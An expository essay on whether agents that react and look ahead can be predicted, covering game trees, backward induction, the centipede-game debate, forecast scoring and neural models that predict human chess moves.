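# Can an agent that looks ahead and adapts be predicted by others?

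## What is being predicted when an agent reacts to events?

Game theory, decision theory and the philosophy of science all deal with the problem of predicting what an agent will do. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, an army or a chess program. Some agents decide all their actions in advance. An agent is *responsive* if its next action depends instead on what has happened so far, including what others have done. For example, a chess player picks each move only after seeing the opponent's last one, and a general who meets resistance on one road may take another.

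People who ask whether a responsive agent can be predicted want to know different things. A goalkeeper wants to know which way the next penalty kick will go. A diplomat wants to know how another government would respond to each of several possible moves. Someone who has bet on a match only wants to know who will win. The same agent can be easy to predict for one of these people and nearly impossible for another.

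### Game trees, policies and lookahead

Game theorists picture a responsive agent's situation as a tree. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) starts with a small example. A challenger firm either enters a market or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent, the firm already there, either gives way or fights. Each point where someone must choose is a fork in the tree, each available action is a branch, and the sequence of actions that leads to a fork is a *history*. The payoffs are at the tips of the tree. If the incumbent gives way, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent 1; if they fight, both get nothing; if the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent 2.

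A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history after which it is the agent's turn. Game theorists call this a strategy, but Osborne concedes that the word fits badly, because in ordinary speech a strategy is a plan one intends to carry out, while a policy also covers situations that never arise. For example, the incumbent has a policy for responding to entry even if the challenger stays out, in which case nobody watching the market will see it.

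*Lookahead* means choosing an action by working through possible continuations. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could do this. In his simplest example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The machine scores each of the nine resulting positions from White's side, based on things like the pieces left on the board. Black will presumably choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. *Backward induction* applies the same reasoning from the last decisions of a game all the way back to the first. Nobody can do this from the opening position in chess because there are too many continuations. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities,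 and Shannon estimated that a forty-move game has 10^120 variations. Players and programs instead look some way ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are.

Shannon's machine, as first described, would always make the same move in the same position, so an opponent who beat it once could win again by repeating the same moves. Shannon proposed letting the machine choose at random among moves of nearly equal value. A policy that chooses between actions with fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*, and even an observer who knows the policy completely cannot predict with certainty which action it will choose.

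The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, player A wins a dollar from player B; if they differ, B wins a dollar from A. A player who favors one side loses money to an opponent who notices. If B shows heads 60 percent of the time, for example, A can show heads every time and win 60 percent of the rounds. Only when both players choose heads and tails with equal probability can neither gain by changing policy alone. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use this case to distinguish predicting a player's policy from predicting the player's next move. Each player can forecast the other's policy exactly, as 50 percent heads, and still have no idea which side the other will show next.

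### The move, the policy and the outcome

A forecaster can try to predict an agent's next action, its policy or the outcome. The next action is the easiest to check, because the forecaster only has to wait for it. A policy covers many possible situations, most of which will not occur, so a forecaster may be wrong about it for years without seeing the events that would reveal the mistake.

An outcome is the end state or result of an interaction, such as who wins, as distinct from the actions that lead to it. It can be predicted without predicting those actions. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay about forecasting skilled agents, gave the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.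 The thermostat is the simplest kind of responsive agent. It reacts but does not look ahead, so lookahead cannot be what makes its result easy to predict.

Predictions about any of these targets can be conditional or unconditional, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Karl Popper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a conditional prediction has the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", as in "if attacked, the agent will retreat". An unconditional prediction has the form "Y will take place", as in "the agent will retreat on Tuesday". Popper held that science mostly supplies conditional predictions, and that making an unconditional one also requires knowing that the conditions hold. Astronomers know this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Popper thought that such systems are rare and that human society is not one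 of them.

A deterministic policy is a set of conditional predictions, one for each possible history of events. To predict what the agent will do on a given date, a forecaster must also predict the events the agent will react to, which can be much harder. A general's staff may know that the enemy retreats when attacked but have no idea where the enemy will be next week. Predicting the events is unnecessary only when every history leads to the same outcome, as when a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

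### Where the forecaster stands

A *silent observer* watches an agent and forecasts what it will do, but the agent learns nothing of the forecast. Someone studying the records of old chess games is a silent observer. The forecast can be wrong, but not because the agent reacted to it.

An *opponent* forecasts in order to act, and the agent sees the action. Foster and Young describe a game of matching pennies in which B's recent choices seem to alternate, so A expects tails next. A wants to match and therefore shows tails. But if B can predict A as well as A can predict B, B expects this and shows heads. A's forecast was reasonable, but acting on it made it wrong. Foster and Young say this problem applies to the players. An outside observer may still find steady regularities in the players' average behaviour, including long-run frequencies close to what equilibrium theory predicts, even while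 the players keep guessing wrong.

An agent may learn what a forecaster has predicted it will do, for instance from a newspaper. If the agent always does the opposite, the forecaster is wrong every time, while a third person who hears the forecast and keeps their own prediction private can be right every time. Oakes (1985) used the same device against weather forecasters by supposing that nature sets the chance of rain in response to the forecast.

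### How to score a forecast

Forecasts that name a single action are most simply scored by *accuracy*, the share that turn out right. In chess, move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's first guess is the move the player made. Accuracy means little without a baseline, because a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time among 30 legal chess moves but half the time in matching pennies.

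A strong habit can also raise accuracy so little above the baseline that it looks like noise. In *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011) had students at New York University play 24 rounds of a guessing game from Poe's "The Purloined Letter" that is equivalent to matching pennies. One player picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to guess it. In theory, the guesser should win 50 percent of the rounds, and the guessers won about 53 percent. Even if both players independently favoured 1 and picked it 60 percent of the time, the guesser would win only 52 percent.

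Other forecasts state a probability, and the usual test for these is *calibration*. In an example from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if events assigned a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* specifies that this match must hold for every probability the forecaster uses, not just on average.

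A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still miss how an agent behaves. Suppose a player of matching pennies alternates between heads and tails. A forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of heads before every round is perfectly calibrated but has missed the alternating pattern. The meteorologist Glenn Brier made this point about rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally near 0 or 100 percent.

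Brier's remedy was a score that rewards both virtues. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the modern version for yes-or-no events. Each outcome is recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect score is 0. Against the alternating player, a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who has spotted the pattern scores 0. Brier's original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the numbers. In his paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while repeating "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42.

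### A commander with no secrets

Suppose the commander of an outpost must act on each of three days. Each day, one of two events occurs, an attack or nothing, and the commander then either retreats behind the walls until the next morning or holds the position outside. A commander who ignores events and chooses all three actions in advance has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans.

A responsive commander has far more. On the first day there are two possible histories of events (attack or quiet), on the second day four, and on the third day eight. A rule that covers them all is a table with 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries. Each entry can hold either of two actions, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 different policies. Eight of these are the fixed plans again, with entries that take no notice of the events. The table needs no separate entries for the commander's own past actions, because these follow from the events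 and the rule. (Osborne's definition is stricter. It also demands an action for histories that the commander could reach only by breaking the rule, and on that count the table would have 42 entries.)

An observer who starts with no knowledge of the table learns it slowly. Three days of watching reveal three of the 14 entries, leaving 2^11 = 2,048 policies that fit the observations. Seeing all 14 entries requires at least eight repetitions of the three days, each with a different sequence of events, and a commander who follows the same policy throughout. It is quicker to guess that the table follows a simple principle, such as "retreat when attacked", which fills in all 14 entries at once. Most of the 16,384 policies have no such short description, so forecasters who do well with this little evidence are assuming that the agent's policy is one of those that do.

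Suppose the observer now has the complete table, and a fair coin decides each day whether an attack comes. The commander's rule is to retreat on days of attack and hold on quiet days. The eight possible sequences of events are equally likely, and each leads to a different sequence of actions. Any sequence of actions the observer predicts beforehand has a 1 in 8 chance of being right, the same as if someone who had never heard of the commander picked one of the eight at random.

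This extreme case arises in 128 of the 16,384 policies, those in which an attack and a quiet day always call for different actions, whatever came before. A commander who holds until the first attack and retreats every day from then on is easier to predict. If an attack comes on the first day, he retreats on all three days. The chance of that is one half, so the forecast "retreat, retreat, retreat" is right half the time. The table below gives the chance that the best forecast is right for an observer who knows the commander's rule and that a coin toss decides whether each day brings an attack.

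| Commander's rule | All three actions, forecast before day one | Day-three action, forecast before day one | Each action, forecast just after that day's event | Whether an attack ever catches the commander outside, forecast before day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Hold until the first attack, then always retreat | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Retreat only on days of attack | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

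Of the three commanders, the one who always holds has the most predictable actions but the least predictable outcome, because only the coin decides whether an attack comes. The commander who retreats only when attacked has a certain outcome, even though that commander's actions are as uncertain as they could be.

Whether an agent can be predicted depends as much on the forecaster's position as on the agent. If the coin is replaced by an enemy who knows the rule and decides when to attack, that enemy can name all three actions of the commander in the bottom row in advance with certainty, because the enemy's own choices determine what the commander will do. The observer's 1 in 8 chance came entirely from the coin. "Predictable" therefore has no single meaning for a responsive agent, even one that hides nothing and never acts at random.

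## When does looking ahead settle which move a player will make?

The best argument that lookahead makes a player predictable is that an observer can do the same calculation. If a player works through a game to its end and chooses the best move, anyone else who does the same should arrive at the same move. For example, if a chess problem has only one first move that lets White force checkmate in two, anyone who solves it knows what a perfect player would do, without knowing the player's habits or temperament.

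Backward induction is the general method. In Osborne's market-entry game, the incumbent moves last and gets 1 for giving way and nothing for fighting, so it gives way. The challenger therefore gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out, so it enters. For longer games, Apt and Simon (2022) write the method as an algorithm in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. The algorithm finds a fork where every available action ends the game, picks the action with the highest payoff for the mover, and replaces the fork with that action's payoffs. It repeats this step on the smaller tree until only the starting point remains. Together, the chosen actions form a complete policy for every player.

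### What Zermelo and Kuhn proved

The method works for finite games of perfect information. In these games, play always ends, each player has a limited number of actions at every turn, and everyone sees all the earlier moves. Tic-tac-toe is an example, but poker is not because players hide their cards.

The oldest theorem about such games is named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. In its usual form, the theorem is that either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that Zermelo was more interested in how many moves a player needs to win from a winning position. His answer was that the player never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He reasoned that a longer win would have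 to repeat a position, and White could have played the first time what it played the second time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected that this assumes Black would also play the same way both times. Another Hungarian, László Kalmár, closed this gap in the proof in a paper of 1928/29 and stated the theorem in full. Zermelo's paper contains no backward induction, although many textbooks credit him with it.

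Apt and Simon give a short modern proof. They start with a game without draws and work back from the end, labelling each position with the player who can force a win from it. A position where White is to move is labelled "White" if at least one move leads to a "White" position, and "Black" if every move leads to a "Black" position. Positions where Black is to move work the same way with the colours reversed, so every position gets a label, including the first. If the game allows draws, counting every draw as a win for Black proves that either White can force a real win or Black can force at least a draw. Counting every draw as a win for White instead proves that either Black can force a real win or White can force at least a draw. Both statements are true of the same game, so if neither player can force a win, both can force a draw.

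Zermelo's proof does not show which of the three cases chess falls under. He remarked that an exact answer would mean chess was no longer really a game.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved a more general theorem in the early 1950s, for any number of players and any payoffs. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of policies, one per player, such that no player gains by being the only one to change policy. Etessami's *Games of Perfect Information* states that every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium in which no player randomises and which remains an equilibrium from every fork onward.

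Players are easier to predict when nobody has to randomise. In matching pennies, equilibrium requires randomising if the players move at the same time, but not if A shows a penny first and B then answers. B wins when the pennies differ, so B will show tails after heads and heads after tails. An observer can predict B's reply to either move and the winner with certainty, but can't predict A's move, because A loses either way and has no reason to prefer one side.

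### What the predictor has to know

Backward induction gives a correct forecast only if the predictor has the payoffs right. If fighting is worth 2 to the incumbent instead of 0, perhaps because a price war would scare off other challengers, the incumbent will fight and the challenger will stay out. So a mistake about one of the incumbent's final payoffs can change the forecast of the challenger's first move.

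The players must also be able to see each other's moves. The two versions of matching pennies have the same actions and prizes, and differ only in whether B sees A's penny before choosing.

Predicting a move by looking ahead requires doing the full calculation, which is easy for tic-tac-toe but which nobody can do for chess. The agent must also reason the same way as the predictor. An observer who calculates further than the agent may find an excellent move that the agent will miss, and so predict the agent's move less accurately than someone who overlooks the same moves.

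Finally, there must be no ties. Apt and Simon show that backward induction gives a single answer when, at each player's turn, no two endings that can still be reached give that player the same payoff. With ties, the algorithm has to make arbitrary choices, and each way of making them produces a different equilibrium. Ties are common in games that people play.

### The race to 100

In the race to 100, two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a running total that starts at 0. Whoever makes the total exactly 100 wins. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) had chess players play it for a $10 prize.

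A player who faces any total from 90 to 99 can win at once. A player who faces 89 has to leave a total between 90 and 99, and so loses against a competent opponent. Reaching 89 is therefore as good as reaching 100. By the same argument, reaching 78 is as good as reaching 89, and so on down in steps of 11 through 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1.

From 50, the only winning move is to add 6 and reach 56. A player who adds less lets the opponent reach 56, and a player who adds more lets the opponent reach 67. From 56, all ten moves lose because the opponent can always bring the total to 67, so lookahead doesn't favor any of them. Lookahead therefore settles a player's move only when the player can win. Of the 100 totals from 0 to 99, 91 have exactly one winning move and the other nine have none.

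Suppose two perfect players start from 0. The first player adds 1 and is certain to win. The loser then has nine turns, each with ten equally bad choices, so the game can go a billion ways, all with the same winner. After the opening move, the winner always adds 11 minus whatever the loser just added. Anyone who knows this rule can name each of the winner's moves as soon as the loser has moved. Before the game starts, though, the winner's later moves are as hard to forecast as the loser's, because each depends on a move the loser chooses freely.

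How far a player looks ahead also matters. From 50, the forced win takes nine moves, counting both sides. A player who searches seven moves ahead sees no difference between the ten options. A player who searches eight moves ahead sees that adding 7, 8, 9 or 10 loses, since the opponent then wins on the eighth move, but cannot tell the other six apart. If players choose at random among moves that look equally good, an observer's best guess is right 1 time in 10 for a player who searches seven moves ahead, 1 time in 6 for eight moves and every time for nine. At 56, however, searching further does not make the player more predictable, because no move is better than the others.

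Zermelo had a stricter idea of correct play, which breaks some ties. He counted as correct only moves that win as quickly as possible or, in a lost position, delay the loss as long as possible. This doesn't break the tie for the loser at 56. Each pair of moves adds 11 to the total if the winner plays properly, so the game lasts exactly eight more moves whatever the loser does.

### Tic-tac-toe and chess

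Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both players play perfectly, whichever of the nine squares the first player takes. An observer who knows that both players are perfect can be certain of the result, but if the first player picks the opening move at random, the observer has only a 1 in 9 chance of predicting that move.

If the first player opens in a corner, the only reply that draws is the centre. After any other reply, the first player can force a position with two threats at once, and the opponent can block only one of them. For example, if the first player takes the top left corner and the opponent takes the bottom right, the first player takes the top right. This forces the opponent to block at the top middle. The first player then takes the bottom left, which threatens both the left column and the diagonal through the centre. If the first player opens in the centre instead, four replies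 draw, one in each corner. An observer can therefore predict a perfect opponent's reply with certainty after a corner opening but has only a 1 in 4 chance of guessing it after a centre opening, although the final result is the same. The four corners are mirror images of each other, so an observer who only wants to know the kind of square can confidently predict a corner.

The first player may still have a reason to prefer one opening. Seven of the eight replies to a corner opening lose, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre opening. A player who expects the opponent to make mistakes would do well to start in a corner, while one who expects a perfect opponent has no reason to prefer either opening. An observer can't learn which opponent the player expects by working through the game tree, and has to know what the player thinks of the opponent.

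Chess has the same structure on a larger scale. Its positions have only three possible values: a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so many of them must share a value. Perfect lookahead settles the move only when exactly one move keeps the best result available. That can happen when a player is in check and only one escape saves the game, or when only one recapture avoids defeat. In a lost position every legal move is tied, and in a drawn position every move that keeps the draw is tied. Zermelo's rule helps separate quick wins from slow ones, but not one draw from another.

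Real chess programs rarely have this problem. They usually give slightly different scores to two moves that both lead to a draw, and they play the move with the higher score. An observer with a copy of the program can predict that choice. Knowing the true value of every position would not be enough, because the two moves have the same true value and their scores differ only because of how the program estimates positions.

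### When a tie changes the result

In chess and tic-tac-toe, a tie between equally good moves can affect which move a player makes, but it doesn't change the result. One player's gain is the other's loss, so two endings that are equally good for the mover are also equally good for the opponent. Apt and Simon prove that in games like this, every backward-induction solution gives the same payoffs.

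This fails when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a good, in whole percentages, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing, so a second player who is offered nothing has no reason to prefer either answer. Backward induction therefore has two solutions. In one, the proposer takes 100 percent and the second player accepts. In the other, the second player would reject that split, so the proposer takes 99 percent. How the second player breaks the tie changes each player's share by only one percentage point here, but it can make a much larger difference in other games.

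*On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) describes a game where the result depends entirely on how the players break ties. Player 1 decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. Neither can affect their own payoff directly, so player 2 is indifferent at the last move and backward induction can't determine what they will choose. But suppose player 2 has a policy of returning favours, giving 1 if player 1 gave 1 and giving 0 otherwise. Player 1 then has a clear reason to give 1, and both get 1. If player 2 always gives 0, player 1 gets 0 either way and has no reason to prefer either move.

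Megiddo argues that it is a mistake here to remove ties by changing the payoffs very slightly, as mathematicians often do. A tiny bonus for player 2 may determine player 2's choice, which matters a great deal to player 1, who will act on it. Even an observer who knows every payoff exactly still needs to know how player 2 treats others when player 2's own payoff is the same either way.

### Aumann's theorem and the centipede game

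Suppose there are no ties and everyone knows the payoffs. It may seem obvious that rational players will then follow backward induction, but game theorists have argued about it since the late 1980s. Their usual example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns to stop the game or continue. Apt and Simon use a version with six turns:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
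|---|---|---|
| Ann stops on her first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops on his first turn | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops on her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops on his second turn | 2 | 4 |
| Ann stops on her third turn | 5 | 3 |
| Bob stops on his third turn | 4 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

On his last turn, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. On the turn before, Ann can expect 4 if she continues and 5 if she stops, so she stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Ann stops on her first turn. She gets 1 and Bob gets nothing, although both would have done far better if neither had stopped. In experiments, people seldom stop on the first turn.

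In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that players follow backward induction if there are no ties and their rationality is common knowledge at the start. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann calls players rational if they never choose an action when they know of a policy that would give them a higher payoff. This must hold at all of their forks, even those they know play will never reach. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, later proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The disagreement is therefore about what the assumptions mean and whether they are reasonable.

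Backward induction requires less knowledge than Aumann assumed. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player only needs to know about those who move later. The last player must be rational, the one before must be rational and know this, and so on back to the first move. They also prove that no weaker condition on knowledge and rationality is enough, so the chain of knowledge must still be as long as the game.

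A fairly small doubt is enough to change the forecast. Ann gets 1 by stopping on her first turn. If she continues, she gets nothing if Bob stops, but if he continues she can stop on her second turn and get 3. Continuing is therefore better for her if she thinks the chance that Bob will continue is more than 1 in 3. The same threshold applies to Bob on his first turn. He gets 2 by stopping, while continuing gets him 1 if Ann then stops and lets him get 4 if she continues.

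### What should Bob think if Ann continues?

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, and Philip Reny and others developed similar objections. The forecast that Ann will stop depends on what Bob would do if she continued. But Bob would then have seen her do something that common knowledge of rationality rules out. He might decide that she is not rational, or that she expects something of him that he has not thought of. If he now thinks the chance that she will continue again is more than 1 in 3, his best move is to continue as well. If Ann can foresee this, it makes sense for her to continue, since she will get at least 3 instead of 1. Binmore holds that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction policies once someone had left the expected path.

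In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) uses one game to argue that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible course of play. Even if it is a common belief at the start, an unexpected move may end that belief, and a player who foresees this can have good reason to make that move.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replied that the objection is unsound, and also offered a proof that avoids it. The new proof assumes only common knowledge that players choose rationally at the turns they actually reach. Suppose that, under this assumption, the game could last beyond Ann's first turn. There must then be a last turn that play can reach. Say it is Ann's third. On the turn before, Bob knows that play will go no further than Ann's third turn, so he knows she will stop there and leave him with 3. He could have had 4 by stopping himself, so continuing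 was irrational. The same contradiction arises for any other last turn except Ann's first, so she must stop immediately. Aumann points out that this assumption is enough in the centipede game but not in every game of perfect information.

For the general case, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker built a model in which common knowledge of rationality does not lead to backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann's theorem. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* showed that both results are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Aumann keeps the players' policies and knowledge fixed and checks whether each choice would be rational from that point on. Stalnaker considers the most similar situation in which play reaches that point, where Bob may have quite different beliefs about Ann.

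The meaning of "know" matters too. Aumann's theorem requires absolute certainty, and he warns that belief with probability 1 is not a substitute. Nobody can know something false, so if Ann continues, her rationality was never common knowledge. Reny's argument is about belief, which can be wrong. Binmore eventually accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets knowledge suitably. Reny's version is more relevant for forecasting real players, because an observer can at most believe strongly that Ann and Bob are rational and trust each other to be.

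None of this affects the winner's move in the race to 100. Levitt and colleagues point out that the winning policy there does not depend on what a player believes about the opponent. A player at 50 who adds 6 and continues correctly will beat an expert, a beginner or someone choosing numbers at random, so a surprising move by the opponent is no reason to change plan.

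## How well can the next move in chess and similar games be predicted?

Even perfect lookahead would determine a single chess move in only some positions, and people don't look ahead perfectly. Researchers therefore predict human moves by training neural networks on records of past games. The most accurate general model, Maia-3, predicts the exact move played in 57.1 percent of positions from fast online games, compared with about 3 percent for a random guess.

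### How the models learn

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on blitz games played on the chess website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for all their moves. During training, the network assigns a probability to each move in a position, and the training program then adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the move the human made. Over many repetitions, the network learns to reproduce what people tend to play, including their mistakes. It does not search through continuations as a chess program would.

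The network also receives both players' ratings, which are calculated from their results and run from about 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest. Ratings matter because players of different strength choose different moves in the same position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which an older model, Maia-2, predicts a blunder when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one.

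Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from 2022, which another group had assembled to test its own model, Allie. Several models have now been scored on move-matching accuracy with these positions:

| Model | Year | Receives earlier moves | Searches ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | No | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | No | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2025 | Yes | No | 55.7% |
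| Allie with search | 2025 | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | Yes | No | 57.1% |

The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on players of a different strength. Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the player's rating as an input. Allie predicts the next move from the moves so far, as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Maia-3 again takes the board as its input, square by square, and predicts moves more accurately than Allie with less than a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

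### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Allie's test excludes the first ten moves of every game, because a model can easily memorise common openings. It also excludes everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, because people play more erratically when they are short of time. Maia-3's 57.1 percent therefore applies only to blitz moves after the first ten, while both players still have at least 30 seconds.

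*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.23 percent accuracy for the model of the same name on a different test. That test used 1.1 million positions from rapid games, which last longer than blitz games, and kept the opening moves and time scrambles. It took the same number of positions from each of 11 rating groups.

The choice of test alone can change a score by more than two points, so the two-point gap between Maia-3 and Otter doesn't establish that Maia-3 is that much better. Maia-2 scores 52.0 percent on the Allie positions, while its developers reported 53.25 percent on their own. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that Maia-2 scored 45.0 percent on the games of 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov.

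### Are stronger players easier to predict?

They are, up to a point. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, ran Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same positions from rapid games:

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Otter's accuracy follows a similar pattern, rising from 49.48 percent for players rated below 1100 to a peak of 57.38 percent for those rated 1900 to 1999, then falling to 56.80 percent for higher-rated players.

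A forecast can fail because the player is inconsistent, which no model can fix, or because the model has missed a regularity in the player's moves. Monroe and colleagues think inconsistency is the main problem with weaker players, whose play is simple but erratic. Accuracy for these players seems to level off at around 50 percent however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder for a network to learn, so a better model can improve accuracy more. In Carlson's figures, which fit this account, replacing Maia-2 with Maia-3 adds 3.4 points of accuracy in the weakest group and 9.2 points for players rated between 2500 and 2800.

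The drop in accuracy at high ratings is harder to interpret. Kumar S attributes Otter's drop to the variety of players above 2000, who range from club players to titled professionals. That can't fully explain the drop for Maia-3, which occurs only at much higher ratings. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the very best players really are less predictable. Carlson suspects a shortage of data, because Maia-3's training gave all players above 2600 together no more weight than a single 100-point band at lower ratings.

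### What earlier moves and the clock add

A perfect chess player could choose the next move from the board and a few details, such as whether castling is still allowed, without knowing how the position came about. Human players follow plans and have habits, so their earlier moves may help a predictor even when the board is visible.

Monroe and colleagues measured how much earlier positions help a small version of Maia-3 predict the next move. Its accuracy was 54.0 percent with only the current position and 55.4 percent with the previous seven as well. Going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. The earlier positions helped most in predicting the moves of weaker players.

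Kumar S found a much bigger effect. Otter scored 47.61 percent from the position and ratings alone, and 52.85 percent with the last 20 moves added. But the first figure is low for a model of this kind, and Maia-2 does better without any history. Otter's largest gain from the added information, 12.6 points, came in the first five moves, when the board already shows most of what has happened. This suggests the basic version of Otter made poor use of the position and the extra inputs partly compensated. Maia-3's gain of 1.4 points is probably a better guide to how much history helps a good predictor.

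Adding information about the clock improved Otter's predictions by another 2.38 points. The model receives the type of game and the fraction of time the player has left, so its predictions can differ between a player with eight minutes left and one with eight seconds. The improvement was at least two points in every rating group.

With all its inputs, Otter predicts 52.5 percent of moves in the opening, 55.8 percent in the middlegame and 62.5 percent in the endgame. The move played is among its first five guesses 91 percent of the time. Its main weakness is predicting blunders, because any particular blunder is rare and a model that predicts the most common move will hardly ever predict it.

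### How much does it help to know the player?

A rating describes a whole population of players. Studying one person's games has so far improved predictions only slightly over those based on a rating.

Early attempts retrained a copy of Maia for each individual, which only helped if the person had played about 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that a typical player takes about 1,000 hours to play that many. Their method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. It first learns profiles of players with long records. For a newcomer, it blends the profiles that most resemble the newcomer's play and adjusts the result to fit the available games. With 20 games, accuracy rises from Maia-2's 51.46 percent to 53.22 percent. With 500 games, it reaches 53.65 percent.

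The same 20 games are enough to identify the player among 1,100 candidates with 89 percent accuracy. Players do have recognisable styles, but a style is a slight preference that becomes visible over hundreds of moves and seldom changes the best guess about any one of them. Tang and colleagues point out that a player won't always make the same move in the same position, so even a perfect profile would leave many moves uncertain.

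Carlson added personal profiles to a model for players rated above 3000 and gained only 0.2 points in blitz. The profiles improved the forecast probabilities most for the weakest players, who choose from a wider range of moves, and in the opening, where people have favourite lines. They did not help when players had less than ten seconds left.

### Does it help if the predictor looks ahead?

If players choose their moves by looking ahead, a predictor that also looks ahead should have an advantage. One test of this is Allie, whose search uses networks trained on human games and runs longer in positions where Allie predicts a person will think longer. Adding the search raised its accuracy at predicting moves from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

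In the study of twentieth-century players, adding a search made the forecasts much less accurate. Sogliuzzo and colleagues first tuned Maia-2 to each of the 16 players, which raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. They then added a tree search, which tries out continuations and focuses on the promising ones, and used the move it examined most as the forecast. This lowered accuracy to 26.3 percent.

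The same search improved the model by another measure, which compares the overall distribution of its moves with the distribution in the player's own games. Sogliuzzo and colleagues found that adding search reduced the average distance between the two from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means they are identical. They caution that search may simply have smoothed out the model's choices. If the result holds up, though, a model can become better at imitating the kinds of moves a player makes while becoming worse at predicting which move comes next.

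Carlson's model, Matilda, uses search differently. It starts with the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities. The chess engine Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, then evaluates each one. A second, small network, trained on human games, adjusts Maia-3's probabilities based on those evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

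Matilda had also trained on extra games by top players, so Carlson also trained two versions of it on identical data, one with the engine's scores and one without. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. The benefit of the engine's scores grew steadily with the player's rating, from 2800 upwards. (Below 2800 Carlson mostly did not supply engine scores for blitz games, so Matilda's small gains there do not show whether search would help.)

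The engine's scores improved the forecast most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player found the engine's first choice. They made the forecast slightly worse when the player chose any other move. This pattern is expected if search helps only when the player's own calculation reaches the same answer. The results also suggest that the drop in Maia-3's accuracy for the strongest players is largely due to a limitation of the model, because players above 3000 become the easiest group to predict once the predictor can calculate. The evidence comes from only 105 players, because Carlson had to remove many accounts belonging to chess programs or cheats.

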